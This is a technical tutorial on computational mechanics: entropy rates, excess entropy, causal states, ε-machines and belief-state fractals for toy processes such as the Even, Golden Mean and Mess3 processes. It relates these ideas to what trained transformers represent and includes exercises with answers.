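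A real model starts each sequence with no context, so its loss can't reach the entropy rate at once. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, show that the lowest possible expected loss at position L is h(L). The minimum total loss over a window of L tokens is H(L), which exceeds hL by the information those tokens contain about everything after them. For the Even Process with a window of six, the best possible average is 4.804/6, or 0.801 bits per symbol. A researcher who compared a trained network's average loss with the entropy rate of 0.667 could wrongly conclude that the network had failed to learn.

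The same group trained transformers on several small processes, including the Even Process and a Golden Mean Process with the symbols swapped. During training, the loss at each position approached the calculated h(L). Across positions, the loss was flat after the first token for the Golden Mean Process but kept declining for the Even Process. They argue that this explains part of in-context learning, a language model's ability to improve at a task as it reads more of the prompt. If the data are stationary and context reduces uncertainty, a well-trained predictor's loss must fall along the sequence. Their argument covers prompts that resemble the training data, and they leave other prompts to future work.

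In another of their experiments, each sequence comes from a single coin, drawn at random from N coins with different biases. The model must infer the bias as it reads. The past gives information about the future only by helping to identify the coin, so the excess entropy is at most log2 N bits. In the limit of infinitely many coins, h(L) − h shrinks roughly as 1/(2L) nats. The sum over all lengths then grows without limit, so the excess entropy is infinite. The excess entropy of natural language may also be infinite. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) states that it grows with the square root of the number of characters.

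For a toy process, a researcher can calculate the entropy rate, and so the best possible loss, before training anything. The trained network's loss has to be measured on fresh sequences, because a network that memorises its training data can score below the entropy rate on that data. Nobody knows the entropy rate of natural language, and a model's loss on new text gives only an upper bound.

Even a loss close to the minimum is weak evidence about what a network has learned. On long sequences, the previous section's ten-symbol table for the Even Process has a loss of h(11), only 0.008 bits above the entropy rate. A network that had learned this table would lose track of the hidden state in every long run of 1s, despite its low loss. To distinguish it from a network that keeps track of the state, a researcher has to test those runs separately or look inside the network.

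### Calculating the entropy rate from a machine

Working out H(L) by listing words soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible words can double with each extra symbol. For some machines there is a shortcut. A machine is **unifilar** if the current state and the next symbol fix the next state, as in the usual machines for both example processes. Its entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next symbol in each state, averaged over the stationary distribution π:

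**h = −Σ π_i Σ P(x|i) log2 P(x|i)**

The outer sum runs over states i and the inner one over symbols x. In both processes, state A emits either of two symbols with probability 1/2, and state B always emits the same symbol. A has a stationary probability of 2/3, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 of a bit.

The formula works because an observer who knows the starting state of a unifilar machine can determine each later state from the symbols she reads. By the chain rule, each symbol then adds the average uncertainty in the formula to the total entropy. If she doesn't know the starting state, the total differs by at most the entropy of that state. This bound doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, so the difference doesn't affect the rate.

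The argument fails if a symbol can lead from one state to two different next states. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020) illustrate this in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* with the Simple Nonunifilar Source, which has two states. State A always emits a 1, then stays or moves to B with equal probability. State B either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. After a 0, the observer knows the machine is in A. After the next 1, the machine could be in either state, and the observer stays uncertain until the next 0.

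The formula above gives half a bit for this machine, which is too low because it assumes that the observer knows the state. Jurgens and Crutchfield write the formula with a sum over transitions instead of symbols. The two versions agree for unifilar machines, where each symbol from a state labels a single transition. For this machine, their version gives 1 bit, which is too high because it also counts the invisible choice between staying in A and leaving it. Crutchfield and Feldman calculate the true value as about 0.678 bits.

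A correct calculation replaces the hidden states with the observer's beliefs about them. In this example, every extra 1 produces a new belief, so there are infinitely many beliefs to average over. David Blackwell wrote the entropy rate as an integral over beliefs in 1957, but the integral is hard to evaluate. *An efficient algorithm for the entropy rate of a hidden Markov model with unambiguous symbols* (2014) still described finding a tractable general formula as an open problem.

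A good numerical estimate is much easier to get. Jurgens and Crutchfield generate one long sequence, update the belief after each symbol, and average the entropy of the resulting forecasts. Reaching 1% accuracy takes about 10,000 symbols, multiplied by a factor that is larger when the correlation between successive forecasts decays more slowly.

### Summaries of the past

A predictor with limited memory has to work from a summary of what it has seen. The **data-processing inequality** sets a limit on any such summary. If R is the result of some calculation on the past, then

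**I[R; future] ≤ I[past; future]**

Processing the past cannot add information about the future. A summary R of the past is a **sufficient statistic** for prediction if it has as much mutual information with the future as the whole past does. (If the excess entropy is infinite, the condition is instead that the past gives no further help in predicting the future once R is known.) For the Golden Mean Process, the last symbol is sufficient. For the Even Process, it is enough to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even.

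The whole past is also a sufficient statistic, but it includes more detail than prediction requires. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can calculate it from every other sufficient statistic, so it keeps only the distinctions needed for prediction. Riechers and colleagues construct the minimal statistic by grouping all histories that imply the same probabilities for the whole future, as the forecaster in the café did with receipts.

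A neural network's activations at each position are a function of the tokens up to that point, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about the future than those tokens do. But mutual information measures how much information is present, not how easy it is to extract. The raw tokens of an Even Process sequence determine whether the length of the last run of 1s is odd or even, but a linear probe on those tokens can't generally recover this. A network's activations may encode it in a form that a linear probe can recover. This is why interpretability researchers fit probes instead of just estimating mutual information.

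A sufficient summary must have an entropy of at least E, and often more. In the Golden Mean Process, the last symbol is a sufficient summary with an entropy of 0.918 bits, although the past and the future share only 0.252 bits. The entropy of the minimal sufficient summary is called the statistical complexity, which is central to the next section.

### Reading and exercises

Chapter 4 of Cover and Thomas is again the standard reading on entropy rates. Their chapter 2 covers everything in this section about single variables and pairs, including sufficient statistics and the data-processing inequality. Crutchfield's reading list for *Physics of Information* adds chapter 1 and parts of chapters 5 and 7, on compression and noisy channels, which can wait. The next two lectures on the list cover the paper by Crutchfield and Feldman, which is the best source for the block entropy curve and its worked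 examples. A newcomer can skip that paper's material on transient information at first. The first two chapters of Feldman's notes introduce the same curve more gently in 22 pages, but they leave out sufficient statistics and the data-processing inequality.

1. A coin lands heads with probability 0.7. Find its entropy rate and excess entropy. (0.881 bits and 0.)
2. A sequence repeats 10101100 for ever, and all eight starting points are equally likely. Find both quantities. (0 and 3 bits.)
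3. A predictor of the Golden Mean Process always gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. What is its loss, and how much of that is relative entropy? (1 bit, of which 1/3.)
4. Change the Golden Mean machine so that state A emits a 0 with probability 0.9. Find both quantities. (About 0.247 and 0.751 bits, so the process becomes more predictable while its past reveals more about its future.)
5. Use the word formula to find the probabilities of all eight three-symbol words in the Even Process, and check that H(3) is 2.585 bits.

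## Causal states and the ε-machine

In computational mechanics, the minimal sufficient summary of the past comes from a single definition. Two pasts are equivalent if they give every possible continuation the same probability:

**p ~ q if P(w | p) = P(w | q) for every word w**

Here p and q are infinitely long pasts, and P(w | p) is the probability that w comes immediately after p. Each class of equivalent pasts is a **causal state**. The café's forecaster, who sorted receipts by the number of stamps on the card, was sorting pasts into causal states.

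The condition covers words of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield suggest picturing it as a series of finer and finer groupings. The first grouping puts together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The second splits any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, the third does the same for the next three, and so on. The causal states are the groups that remain when longer words would cause no more splits. A process may have a few causal states or infinitely many.

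When a process emits a symbol, that symbol joins the end of the past, and the longer past belongs to a causal state too. Labelled transition matrices can therefore describe the moves between causal states. The causal states and these matrices together make up the **ε-machine**. It is a hidden Markov model, so the earlier formulas for π and for the probability of a word still work. The entropy of its stationary distribution is the **statistical complexity**:

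**C_μ = −Σ π_i log2 π_i**

This is the average amount of information, in bits, that an observer must hold about the past to predict as well as possible.

### Why the ε-machine is unifilar

The ε-machine would not be unifilar if two pasts p and q in the same causal state could land in different causal states after the same symbol x. The definition of conditional probability rules that out. For any word w,

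**P(w | px) = P(xw | p) / P(x | p)**

where px is the past p followed by x. Both probabilities on the right are forecasts from p. Since q is equivalent to p, it gives the same two numbers, so P(w | qx) equals P(w | px) for every w. So px and qx are equivalent, and they belong to the same causal state.

This argument uses the full definition, because to show that px and qx agree about words of length n, we need p and q to agree about words of length n + 1. The proof would fail if we had grouped pasts only by their forecasts of the next symbol.

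Because the ε-machine is unifilar, an observer who knows the current causal state can discard the past and update the state using only each new symbol. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this property "deterministic", a term from automata theory that can mislead newcomers because the symbols are still random.

### Two examples by hand

We can find the causal states from a unifilar machine for the process, without comparing infinite pasts one by one, if the past determines which state the machine is in. All pasts that lead to the same state are then equivalent, so we only have to merge any states that give the same distribution over futures.

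In the Golden Mean Process, the last symbol determines the machine's state, so there are at most two causal states. Only A can emit a 0, so the distribution over future symbols differs between A and B. Both are therefore causal states, and the two-state machine is the ε-machine. With π = (2/3, 1/3), the statistical complexity is 0.918 bits, the same as the entropy of a single symbol.

In the Even Process, the machine is in A after an even number of 1s since the last 0 (counting zero as even) and in B after an odd number. Again, A can emit a 0 and B can't, so there are two causal states. Pasts ending in 0, 011 and 01111 all belong to A. A past of only 1s belongs to neither state, but it has probability zero. The stationary distribution is the same as before, so the statistical complexity is again 0.918 bits.

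### The three theorems

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other summary of the past. An alternative summary R can be any function of the past, such as the last symbol or the number of 1s since the last 0. They assume that symbols from a discrete alphabet arrive at discrete times, that the process is stationary, and that its exact word probabilities are known. They also assume that the predictor can use only the process's own past. In 1999 they expected most of these assumptions could be relaxed, but were unsure about stationarity. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* (Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2002) uses a weaker condition than stationarity, which is that the forecast from a given past is the same whenever that past occurs.

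The first theorem is that no summary predicts better than the causal state S. For every length L,

**H[next L symbols | R] ≥ H[next L symbols | S]**

The data-processing inequality implies that R can't leave less uncertainty about the future than the whole past does. The causal state leaves exactly as much, because all the pasts in a causal state lead to the same forecast.

The second theorem is that any rival that predicts equally well at every length has an entropy of at least C_μ. If a rival put pasts from two causal states into one class, its forecast for that class would be an average of two different forecasts, and the entropy of that average is higher than the average of the two entropies. In the Golden Mean Process, for example, merging A and B raises the uncertainty about the next symbol from 0.667 to 0.918 bits. An equally good rival can therefore subdivide causal states but can't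 mix them, so the causal state is a function of the rival's class. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable, so C_μ is at most the rival's entropy, H[R].

The third theorem is uniqueness. Since an equally good rival R determines S, the chain rule gives

**H[R] = C_μ + H[R|S]**

If R has the same finite entropy as the causal states, then H[R|S] is zero, so S also determines R. The two summaries therefore group pasts into the same classes, except possibly on a set of pasts with total probability zero, such as the unbroken run of 1s.

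A three-state predictor of the Golden Mean Process shows what a wasteful rival looks like:

| State | Number of 1s since the last 0 | After a 1 | After a 0 | Stationary probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | odd | to Y | to Z | 4/9 |
| Y | even, at least two | to X | to Z | 2/9 |
| Z | none | to X | impossible | 1/3 |

X and Y each emit a 0 or a 1 with probability 1/2, and Z always emits a 1. The forecasts are as good as possible, since their average loss equals the entropy rate, 2/3 of a bit. But the states have an entropy of 1.53 bits, 0.61 more than the causal states, because X and Y split A according to whether the number of 1s is odd or even. That distinction helps predict the Even Process but doesn't help here.

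The theorems rank summaries of the past, but a generator's hidden states may not be a summary of the past. The Simple Nonunifilar Source from the previous section has two hidden states, but predicting its process perfectly requires infinitely many causal states.

### Equal memory, different excess entropy

Both example processes have a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits, but the Golden Mean Process has an excess entropy of only 0.252 bits. The causal state holds everything the past reveals about the future, so the excess entropy E is the mutual information between the causal state and the future:

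**E = C_μ − H[S | future]**

E can therefore never exceed C_μ. In *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009) study the difference C_μ − E, which they call the **crypticity**. It is an observer's uncertainty about the present causal state after seeing the whole future but none of the past.

In the Even Process, the machine emits an even number of 1s before its next 0 if it starts from A, and an odd number if it starts from B. A 0 eventually arrives with probability 1, so someone who sees only the future outputs can work out the starting state by counting the 1s before it. H[S | future] is therefore zero, and E = C_μ = 0.918 bits. Estimating E from block entropies would take much longer, since H(L) − hL has reached only 0.804 bits at length six.

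In the Golden Mean Process, a future that begins with a 0 must have started from A. A future that begins with a 1 could have started from either state, and the two are equally likely, since 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1. Later symbols don't reveal which state it was, because the machine is in A after that 1 in both cases. Two-thirds of futures begin with a 1, and each of these leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the starting state. The crypticity is therefore 2/3 of a bit, and E = 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits.

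So forecasters of the two processes need the same amount of memory, but different amounts of it can be inferred from the future symbols. In the Even Process, everything the forecaster was remembering can eventually be inferred. A forecaster of the Golden Mean Process has to remember whether the last symbol was a 0, because a 0 can't follow another 0. But if the next symbol is a 1, as it usually is, the symbols after it don't depend on what the forecaster remembered.

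The gap between statistical complexity and excess entropy can be much wider. If state A of the Golden Mean machine emitted a 0 with probability 0.01 instead of 1/2, the statistical complexity would be about 0.08 bits and the excess entropy about 0.00014 bits. Excess entropy measures only the information that the past and future share, so using it to estimate a perfect predictor's memory would give an answer too low by a factor of more than 500. Shalizi and Crutchfield warn against this mistake and treat excess entropy as only a lower bound on the information a process stores.

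Crypticity also has little to do with how far back a predictor must look. The Even Process has infinite Markov order and no crypticity, whereas the Golden Mean Process has Markov order 1 and is cryptic.

*Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* gets the same values of E by also reading sequences backwards. It groups futures into reverse causal states by what they imply about the past, just as forward causal states group pasts by what they imply about the future. E is the mutual information between the forward state and the reverse state. For the Golden Mean Process, the forward state depends only on the last symbol and the reverse state only on the next one. Two 0s in a row cannot occur, so only three of the four combinations are possible, and *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) finds three joint states. Knowing the state in one direction can therefore leave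 the other uncertain. In the Even Process, only two combinations occur, even with even and odd with odd, so each state determines the other.

Predicting a process's future and reconstructing its past can take different amounts of memory, even though the entropy rate and the excess entropy are the same in both directions. *Prediction, Retrodiction* includes a process that inserts extra random symbols into a sequence. Its forward states have an entropy of 1.52 bits and its reverse states 1.85 bits. The paper lists a crypticity of 1.333 bits for the Golden Mean process because it adds the values for the two directions. The paper's text also swaps the state labels A and B used in its matrices.

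### Why the next symbol depends on the whole future

The definition of causal states asks for the whole future, but a language model in training has to predict only the next token. A sequence that repeats 001 for ever shows how the two are connected. It has three kinds of past:

| Past ends in | Next symbol | Symbol after that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |

The next symbol is 0 both after 1 and after 10, so grouping pasts only by the next symbol puts these two in one class. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield call such classes precausal states. This process has two precausal states, with an entropy of 0.918 bits, and three causal states, with an entropy of log2 3, or 1.585 bits.

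The two classes predict the next symbol perfectly, but only for one step. Suppose an observer remembers only that the past is in the merged class. She predicts a 0, and a 0 arrives. The symbol after that is another 0 if the past ended in 1, and a 1 if it ended in 10. She didn't keep the information that distinguishes these cases, so she has to guess. In other words, the precausal states aren't unifilar.

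Shalizi and colleagues prove that if a set of states gives the best possible forecast of the next symbol and is also unifilar, it gives the best possible forecast of the whole future. In the proof, the current state gives the probability of the next symbol, that symbol determines the next state, and multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the forecast for a longer sequence. An observer who updates her memory from each symbol alone, and wants every next-symbol forecast to be right, must therefore distinguish all the causal states.

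The words "every next-symbol forecast" matter because someone who needs only a single forecast of the next L symbols can often use less memory, as Shalizi and Crutchfield point out. They describe the causal states as optimal for "the hardest job", predicting futures of all lengths.

### What this implies for a trained network

The theorems apply most directly to a recurrent network, which carries one vector from token to token and has no other access to the past. Suppose its forecasts are exactly right after every possible past. If two pasts produced the same vector, the network would make the same forecasts after both, whatever tokens followed. Since those forecasts are right, the two pasts would have the same distribution over futures and so belong to the same causal state. Pasts in different causal states must therefore produce different vectors.

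A transformer doesn't have to store its memory in one vector, because attention lets it look back at earlier positions. It could predict the 001 sequence by looking up the last two tokens, then outputting 1 after 00 and 0 otherwise. Its final-layer vectors after 1 and after 10 could be identical, and its forecasts would still be perfect. The vectors from all layers and positions together would determine the causal state, but only because they include the tokens themselves. Shai and colleagues recovered belief states from a transformer's residual stream. The theory gave them good reason to look there but didn't guarantee that they would succeed. They note that, before its final step, a network can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token.

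Training may still encourage a transformer to keep such distinctions. In a LessWrong thread, *Is it accurate to summarize the headline result as follows?*, one commenter argues that training minimises error over a whole document, so it rewards more than accuracy on the next token. A reply cites evidence that transformers aren't internally optimised for that wider goal. The quoted research takes it as known that vectors at one position contain information used at later positions, and the open question is why.

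The theorems also don't imply that a trained network is minimal. Next-token loss doesn't penalise extra memory, so the wasteful three-state predictor scores as well as the ε-machine. It therefore doesn't count against the theory if a probe finds that a network separates pasts from the same causal state. But if a recurrent network merged pasts from different causal states, some of its forecasts would be wrong.

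The uniqueness result determines which pasts belong to the same causal state, but it leaves open how a network encodes each state as a vector. A network could predict perfectly even if it arranged these vectors so that no linear probe could decode the states. The linear representations in transformers therefore need a separate explanation.

All of this assumes perfect prediction, which training may not achieve. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a simple planning task on which a transformer and Mamba, a different kind of network, both fail to learn an accurate next-token predictor under standard training. Training the network to predict several tokens in advance appears to fix this. The theorems imply nothing about the internal states of a network that fails in this way. Near-perfect prediction isn't enough either, as the ten-symbol table for the Even Process showed.

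The theorems also assume an infinite past, but a network starts each sequence with none. Before the first 0 of an Even Process sequence, even a perfect predictor can't tell which causal state the process is in and can only assign a probability to each. The experiments therefore look for these probability distributions, called belief states.

### Estimating an ε-machine from data

Several algorithms estimate ε-machines from data when the generator is unknown. Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR), by Shalizi and colleagues, starts with a single state, as if the data were independent tosses of a die. It then examines progressively longer endings of the past, up to a chosen limit, and creates a new state when an ending changes the next-symbol frequencies by a statistically significant amount and fits no existing state. Finally, it splits states until the machine is unifilar. From 10,000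 symbols of the Even Process and endings of at most three symbols, CSSR recovered both causal states and estimated the probability of a 0 from state A as 0.497 instead of 0.5. Its running time grows linearly with the amount of data but, in the worst case, exponentially with the length of the endings. The proof that it converges assumes finitely many causal states. Neural-network researchers seldom need CSSR for toy experiments, because they choose the generator and can calculate the correct states exactly. It is impractical for real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible endings of length two.

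### Reading and exercises

Shalizi and Crutchfield wrote *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (2000) for readers from machine learning, and it states the definitions and theorems without proofs. The proofs are in their longer 1999 paper, which opens with a survey of ideas about patterns. They advise readers who want only the mathematics to skip to the end of that paper's second section.

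1. A sequence repeats 0011 for ever. How many classes of past are there if only the next symbol matters, and how many causal states? (Two and four, with entropies of 1 and 2 bits.)
2. A machine has two states. From either one it emits a 0 or a 1 with probability 1/2, and it changes state after every 1. How many causal states does its process have? (One, because the output is a series of fair coin tosses. The two hidden states make the same forecasts.)
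3. Summarise the past of the Golden Mean Process by its last two symbols. Does this predict as well as the causal states, and what is its entropy? (It does, with an entropy of 1.585 bits. The endings 01 and 11 split state A.)
4. Shai and colleagues use a process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. Find its statistical complexity and its excess entropy. (Both are 1.585 bits, because the whole past and the whole future each reveal the position in the cycle.)
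5. Change the Golden Mean machine so that state A emits a 0 with probability 0.9. Find the statistical complexity and the crypticity. (About 0.998 and 0.247 bits. The difference is the excess entropy of 0.751 bits from the previous section's exercises.)
6. Generate 10,000 symbols from the Even Process and tabulate how often a 1 follows each ending of up to three symbols. Which endings don't reveal the causal state? (Only 1, 11 and 111, after which a 1 follows about 75%, 67% and 75% of the time. After every other ending that occurs, the figure is close to 50% or exactly 100%.)

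## Belief states and the mixed-state presentation

An observer's **belief state**, written η, lists the probability she gives to each hidden state of the generator. Many papers in computational mechanics call it a mixed state.

### The update rule

Suppose the observer's belief is η and the next symbol is x. The probability that the machine is in state i, emits x and moves to state j is η_i times the (i, j) entry of T(x). Summing over i gives the joint probability of the symbol x and the new state j, which is entry j of the row vector ηT(x).

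By Bayes' rule, the probability of state j given x is that joint probability divided by the probability of x. The probability of x is the sum of the whole row, ηT(x)**1**. The new belief is therefore

**η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)**

An observer who knows the machine but has seen no symbols starts with the belief π. After each symbol, the observer updates the belief by applying one step of the forward algorithm and rescaling the resulting row vector so its entries sum to 1.

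In the Even Process, the first belief is (2/3, 1/3). Observing a 1 gives the row (1/3, 1/3), and dividing by its sum, 2/3, gives the new belief (1/2, 1/2). Another 1 gives (1/2, 1/4), which sums to 3/4, so the belief returns to (2/3, 1/3). The observer therefore alternates between these two uncertain beliefs during a run of 1s at the start of the sequence. A 0 changes either belief to (1, 0), because the machine is always in A after a 0.

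### The simplex and the machine of beliefs

The **simplex** is the set of all beliefs over n states. It has n − 1 dimensions because the probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others. For two states it is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty that the system is in one particular state, and the centre gives all three states the same probability. If the triangle is equilateral with a height of 1, the probability that a belief gives to a state is the belief's distance from the side opposite that state's corner.

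The probability of a future word is the belief state η multiplied by a column vector that is fixed for that word. A belief halfway between two others in the simplex therefore gives every word the average of their two probabilities, and beliefs that lie close together give similar probabilities.

The **mixed-state presentation** (MSP) is the machine whose states are the beliefs an observer can reach from π. From the belief η, it emits x with probability ηT(x)**1** and moves to the updated belief η′. It generates the same process as the original machine. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) point out in *Divergent Predictive States* that it is also unifilar, because each symbol leads from a given belief to only one next belief. Building an MSP is therefore a general way to turn a generator into a predictor.

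For the Even Process, it has four states:

| Belief (A, B) | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/3), the start | (1, 0), probability 1/3 | (1/2, 1/2), probability 2/3 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0), probability 1/4 | (2/3, 1/3), probability 3/4 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0), probability 1/2 | (0, 1), probability 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | impossible | (1, 0), probability 1 |

The first two beliefs are transient, meaning the observer eventually leaves them for good. The last two are recurrent and form the ε-machine. An observer who is certain of the state has synchronised to the process.

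The process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit has three hidden states and seven beliefs. Shai and colleagues note that three of these beliefs, the one at the start and the ones after 01 and after 10, make the same forecast for the next symbol, with 0 and 1 equally likely. But after 01 the second symbol ahead is certain to be 0, while after 10 it is 0 with probability 1/4, so a belief contains more information than a next-token forecast.

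### Two hidden states, infinitely many beliefs

All the MSPs so far have been finite. The Simple Nonunifilar Source, from the discussion of entropy rates, has only two hidden states but an infinite MSP. Its matrices are

```
T(0) =   0    0         T(1) =  1/2  1/2
        1/2   0                  0   1/2
```

After a 0, the machine must be in A, so the belief is (1, 0). The first 1 after that gives the row (1/2, 1/2), which is already a belief. The second gives (1/4, 1/2), which rescales to (1/3, 2/3). The third gives (1/6, 1/2), which rescales to (1/4, 3/4). After a 0 and then n 1s, the belief is

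**η = (1/(n+1), n/(n+1))**

Counting paths shows why. The machine might have stayed in A throughout or crossed to B at any one of the n steps. Each of these n + 1 paths involves n choices of probability 1/2, so they are equally likely, and only one ends in A.

Each extra 1 makes B more likely without making it certain, so the belief never repeats until a 0 resets it. After n 1s since the last 0, the probability that the next symbol is a 0 is half the probability of B, or n/(2(n+1)), which gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. Each belief gives a different probability for the next symbol, so each is a separate causal state.

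*Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) treats this machine as an example of a renewal process, in which the gaps between events are independent. In any such process, the number of steps since the last event is a sufficient summary of the past. The event is a 0 here and a 1 in the paper.

The MSP also gives the entropy rate, which the two-state machine couldn't. The count n has a long-run probability of (n+1)/2^(n+2). Averaging the uncertainty of the forecasts with these weights gives 0.678 bits, the value quoted earlier. The statistical complexity, which is the entropy of the counts themselves, is about 2.71 bits. It is finite even though there are infinitely many causal states, because long runs of 1s are rare.

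### The Mess3 process

The best-known example in interpretability research is Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) defined it in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* as a family of processes with two parameters, α and x. Shai and colleagues used one member of the family in their transformer experiment. They give its matrices, and *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* identifies the corresponding parameters as α = 0.85 and x = 0.05.

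With states 1, 2 and 3 and symbols A, B and C, the matrices are

```
          0.765     0.00375   0.00375
T(A)  =   0.0425    0.0675    0.00375
          0.0425    0.00375   0.0675

          0.0675    0.0425    0.00375
T(B)  =   0.00375   0.765     0.00375
          0.00375   0.0425    0.0675

          0.0675    0.00375   0.0425
T(C)  =   0.00375   0.0675    0.0425
          0.00375   0.00375   0.765
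```

Each of the 27 numbers is a transition probability multiplied by a symbol probability. At each step, the machine stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability x = 0.05. It then emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the state it has arrived in. The most likely symbol is A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. That symbol has probability α = 0.85, and the other two have probability 0.075 each. For example, the entry of T(A) for a move from state 2 to state 1 is 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425.

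Readers can easily misread α by one time step. Marzen and Crutchfield list it as the probability of a state's most likely symbol "given the current state", which fits their matrices only if the current state is the one the machine has just entered. If the machine is about to leave state 1, the probability that the next symbol is A is the sum of the first row of T(A), 0.7725, rather than α.

The structure also makes updates easy to do by hand. Each probability p first becomes 0.05 + 0.85p, which accounts for the move. (This 0.85 is 1 − 3x, which equals α only by coincidence.) The favoured state's probability is then multiplied by 0.85 and the other two by 0.075, and all three are rescaled to sum to 1.

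The observer starts from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) by symmetry, and the move leaves this belief unchanged. If the first symbol is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

If the second symbol is also A, allowing for the move gives (0.7725, 0.1138, 0.1138). Multiplying gives (0.6566, 0.0085, 0.0085), and rescaling gives about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013).

If the second symbol is B instead, the multiplication gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085) and the belief is about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The observer now favours state 2, but the earlier A still affects her belief. The order matters, since BA would give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). After AAB, she still favours state 1, with a probability of 0.540, because one B doesn't outweigh two As.

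The observer never synchronises to Mess3. Even with an endless run of As, the probability of state 1 rises only to about 0.989, because at every step the machine might have moved to another state and still emitted an A.

### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Each of the three symbols defines a map from the triangle to itself that takes every belief to its updated version, and a sequence of symbols applies these maps one after another. A set of maps applied at random is an iterated function system. Jurgens and Crutchfield showed that the beliefs about a hidden Markov model's state form the set on which such a system settles.

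The easiest case to picture is another three-state machine, which Jurgens and Crutchfield describe in an appendix to *Divergent Predictive States*. In every state it emits each of three symbols with probability 1/3. After emitting symbol k, it stays in its current state or jumps to state k, with equal probability. Seeing symbol k therefore moves the belief halfway towards corner k.

After one symbol, the belief lies in one of three half-size triangles, one at each corner. No symbol leads to the upside-down triangle between them. After two symbols, the belief lies in one of nine quarter-size triangles, because each map copies the whole arrangement, gap included, into its own corner. Every further symbol repeats this at half the scale. The result is the Sierpinski triangle, a standard example of a fractal.

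Mess3 works the same way, but its maps are less tidy. Any belief after an A is a weighted average of the three beliefs an observer would have if she had been certain of the state just before the A. These three beliefs are the rows of T(A), each rescaled to sum to 1: (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593). So all beliefs after an A lie in the triangle with these corners, which covers about a third of the triangle of all possible beliefs. B and C have matching triangles near their own corners.

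The three triangles leave thin gaps along the sides. They also leave a small gap in the middle, because no symbol leads to a belief in which all three probabilities are below 0.374. The observer's starting belief is in that middle gap, so she never returns to it. Each map then copies the gaps into its own triangle, distorting them because it stretches some regions and compresses others. The triangles also overlap, which fills some of the gaps.

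Because every entry in the three matrices is positive, observers who read the same symbols come to agree. The set of possible beliefs after a long word therefore shrinks towards a single point, as it must for the structure to continue to ever finer scales. Suppose one observer starts certain of state 1 and another certain of state 2. After one A, they assign state 1 the probabilities 0.990 and 0.374. After two, the probabilities are 0.989 and 0.868, and after three they are 0.989 and 0.977.

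A belief's position therefore records the past with the most recent symbol first. The last symbol determines which of the three large pieces contains the belief, the symbol before it determines which smaller piece within that one, and so on. The picture shows where beliefs can lie but not how each symbol moves them, so it isn't the whole MSP.

Marzen and Crutchfield use the box-counting dimension, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a filled area, to measure how fully these sets fill the triangle. For α = 0.6, they estimate the dimension at about 1.8 when x = 0.15 and 1.9 when x = 0.05.

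### When a belief is a causal state

Belief states are defined over the hidden states of a particular generator, whereas causal states depend only on the process. The recurrent belief states coincide with the causal states if different belief states always give different probabilities for future observations.

The Sierpinski machine fails this test completely. It emits each symbol with probability 1/3 whatever its state, so its output is equivalent to rolls of a fair three-sided die. The process has one causal state, but the observer's beliefs range over a fractal, and knowing the current belief doesn't help predict the output. Jurgens and Crutchfield give a similar two-state example, in which the output is fair coin tosses but the beliefs form a Cantor set. They call such cases rare and easy to detect. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) equate recurrent beliefs with causal states, but they assume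 that the generator has as few states as possible.

Mess3 passes. Adding up the rows of T(A) gives the observer's forecast:

**P(A | η) = 0.11375 + 0.65875 η_1**

The forecasts for B and C depend on η_2 and η_3 in the same way, so the three next-symbol probabilities determine the belief. Two different beliefs therefore give different next-symbol probabilities and can't belong to the same causal state. *Transformers learn factored representations* makes the same observation about its Mess3 components. This property simplifies the theory but makes Mess3 a poor test of whether a network represents anything beyond its next-token forecast.

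The argument fails for only two kinds of Mess3 process. If α = 1/3, every state emits every symbol equally often, so the symbols carry no information about the state and the belief stays at the centre. If x = 1/3, the next state does not depend on the current one. In both cases, the three symbols are equally likely at every step, regardless of what came before.

Other machines, such as the one that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, need a test that looks further ahead. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) gives the exact condition. Each word w has a column T(w)**1**, whose entries are the probabilities of w from each hidden state. Two beliefs imply the same future if and only if multiplying their difference by every such column gives zero. If a machine has n hidden states and n of these columns are linearly independent,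 different beliefs always imply different futures.

### Why the statistical complexity of Mess3 is infinite

Mess3 and the Simple Nonunifilar Source both have infinitely many causal states, but only the second has finite statistical complexity, because observers of the two processes can forget the past at different rates.

Suppose a process has finite statistical complexity C_μ and entropy rate h. The current causal state and the next symbol together contain C_μ + h bits. They determine the new causal state, which contains only C_μ bits because the process is stationary. Each update therefore discards h bits on average.

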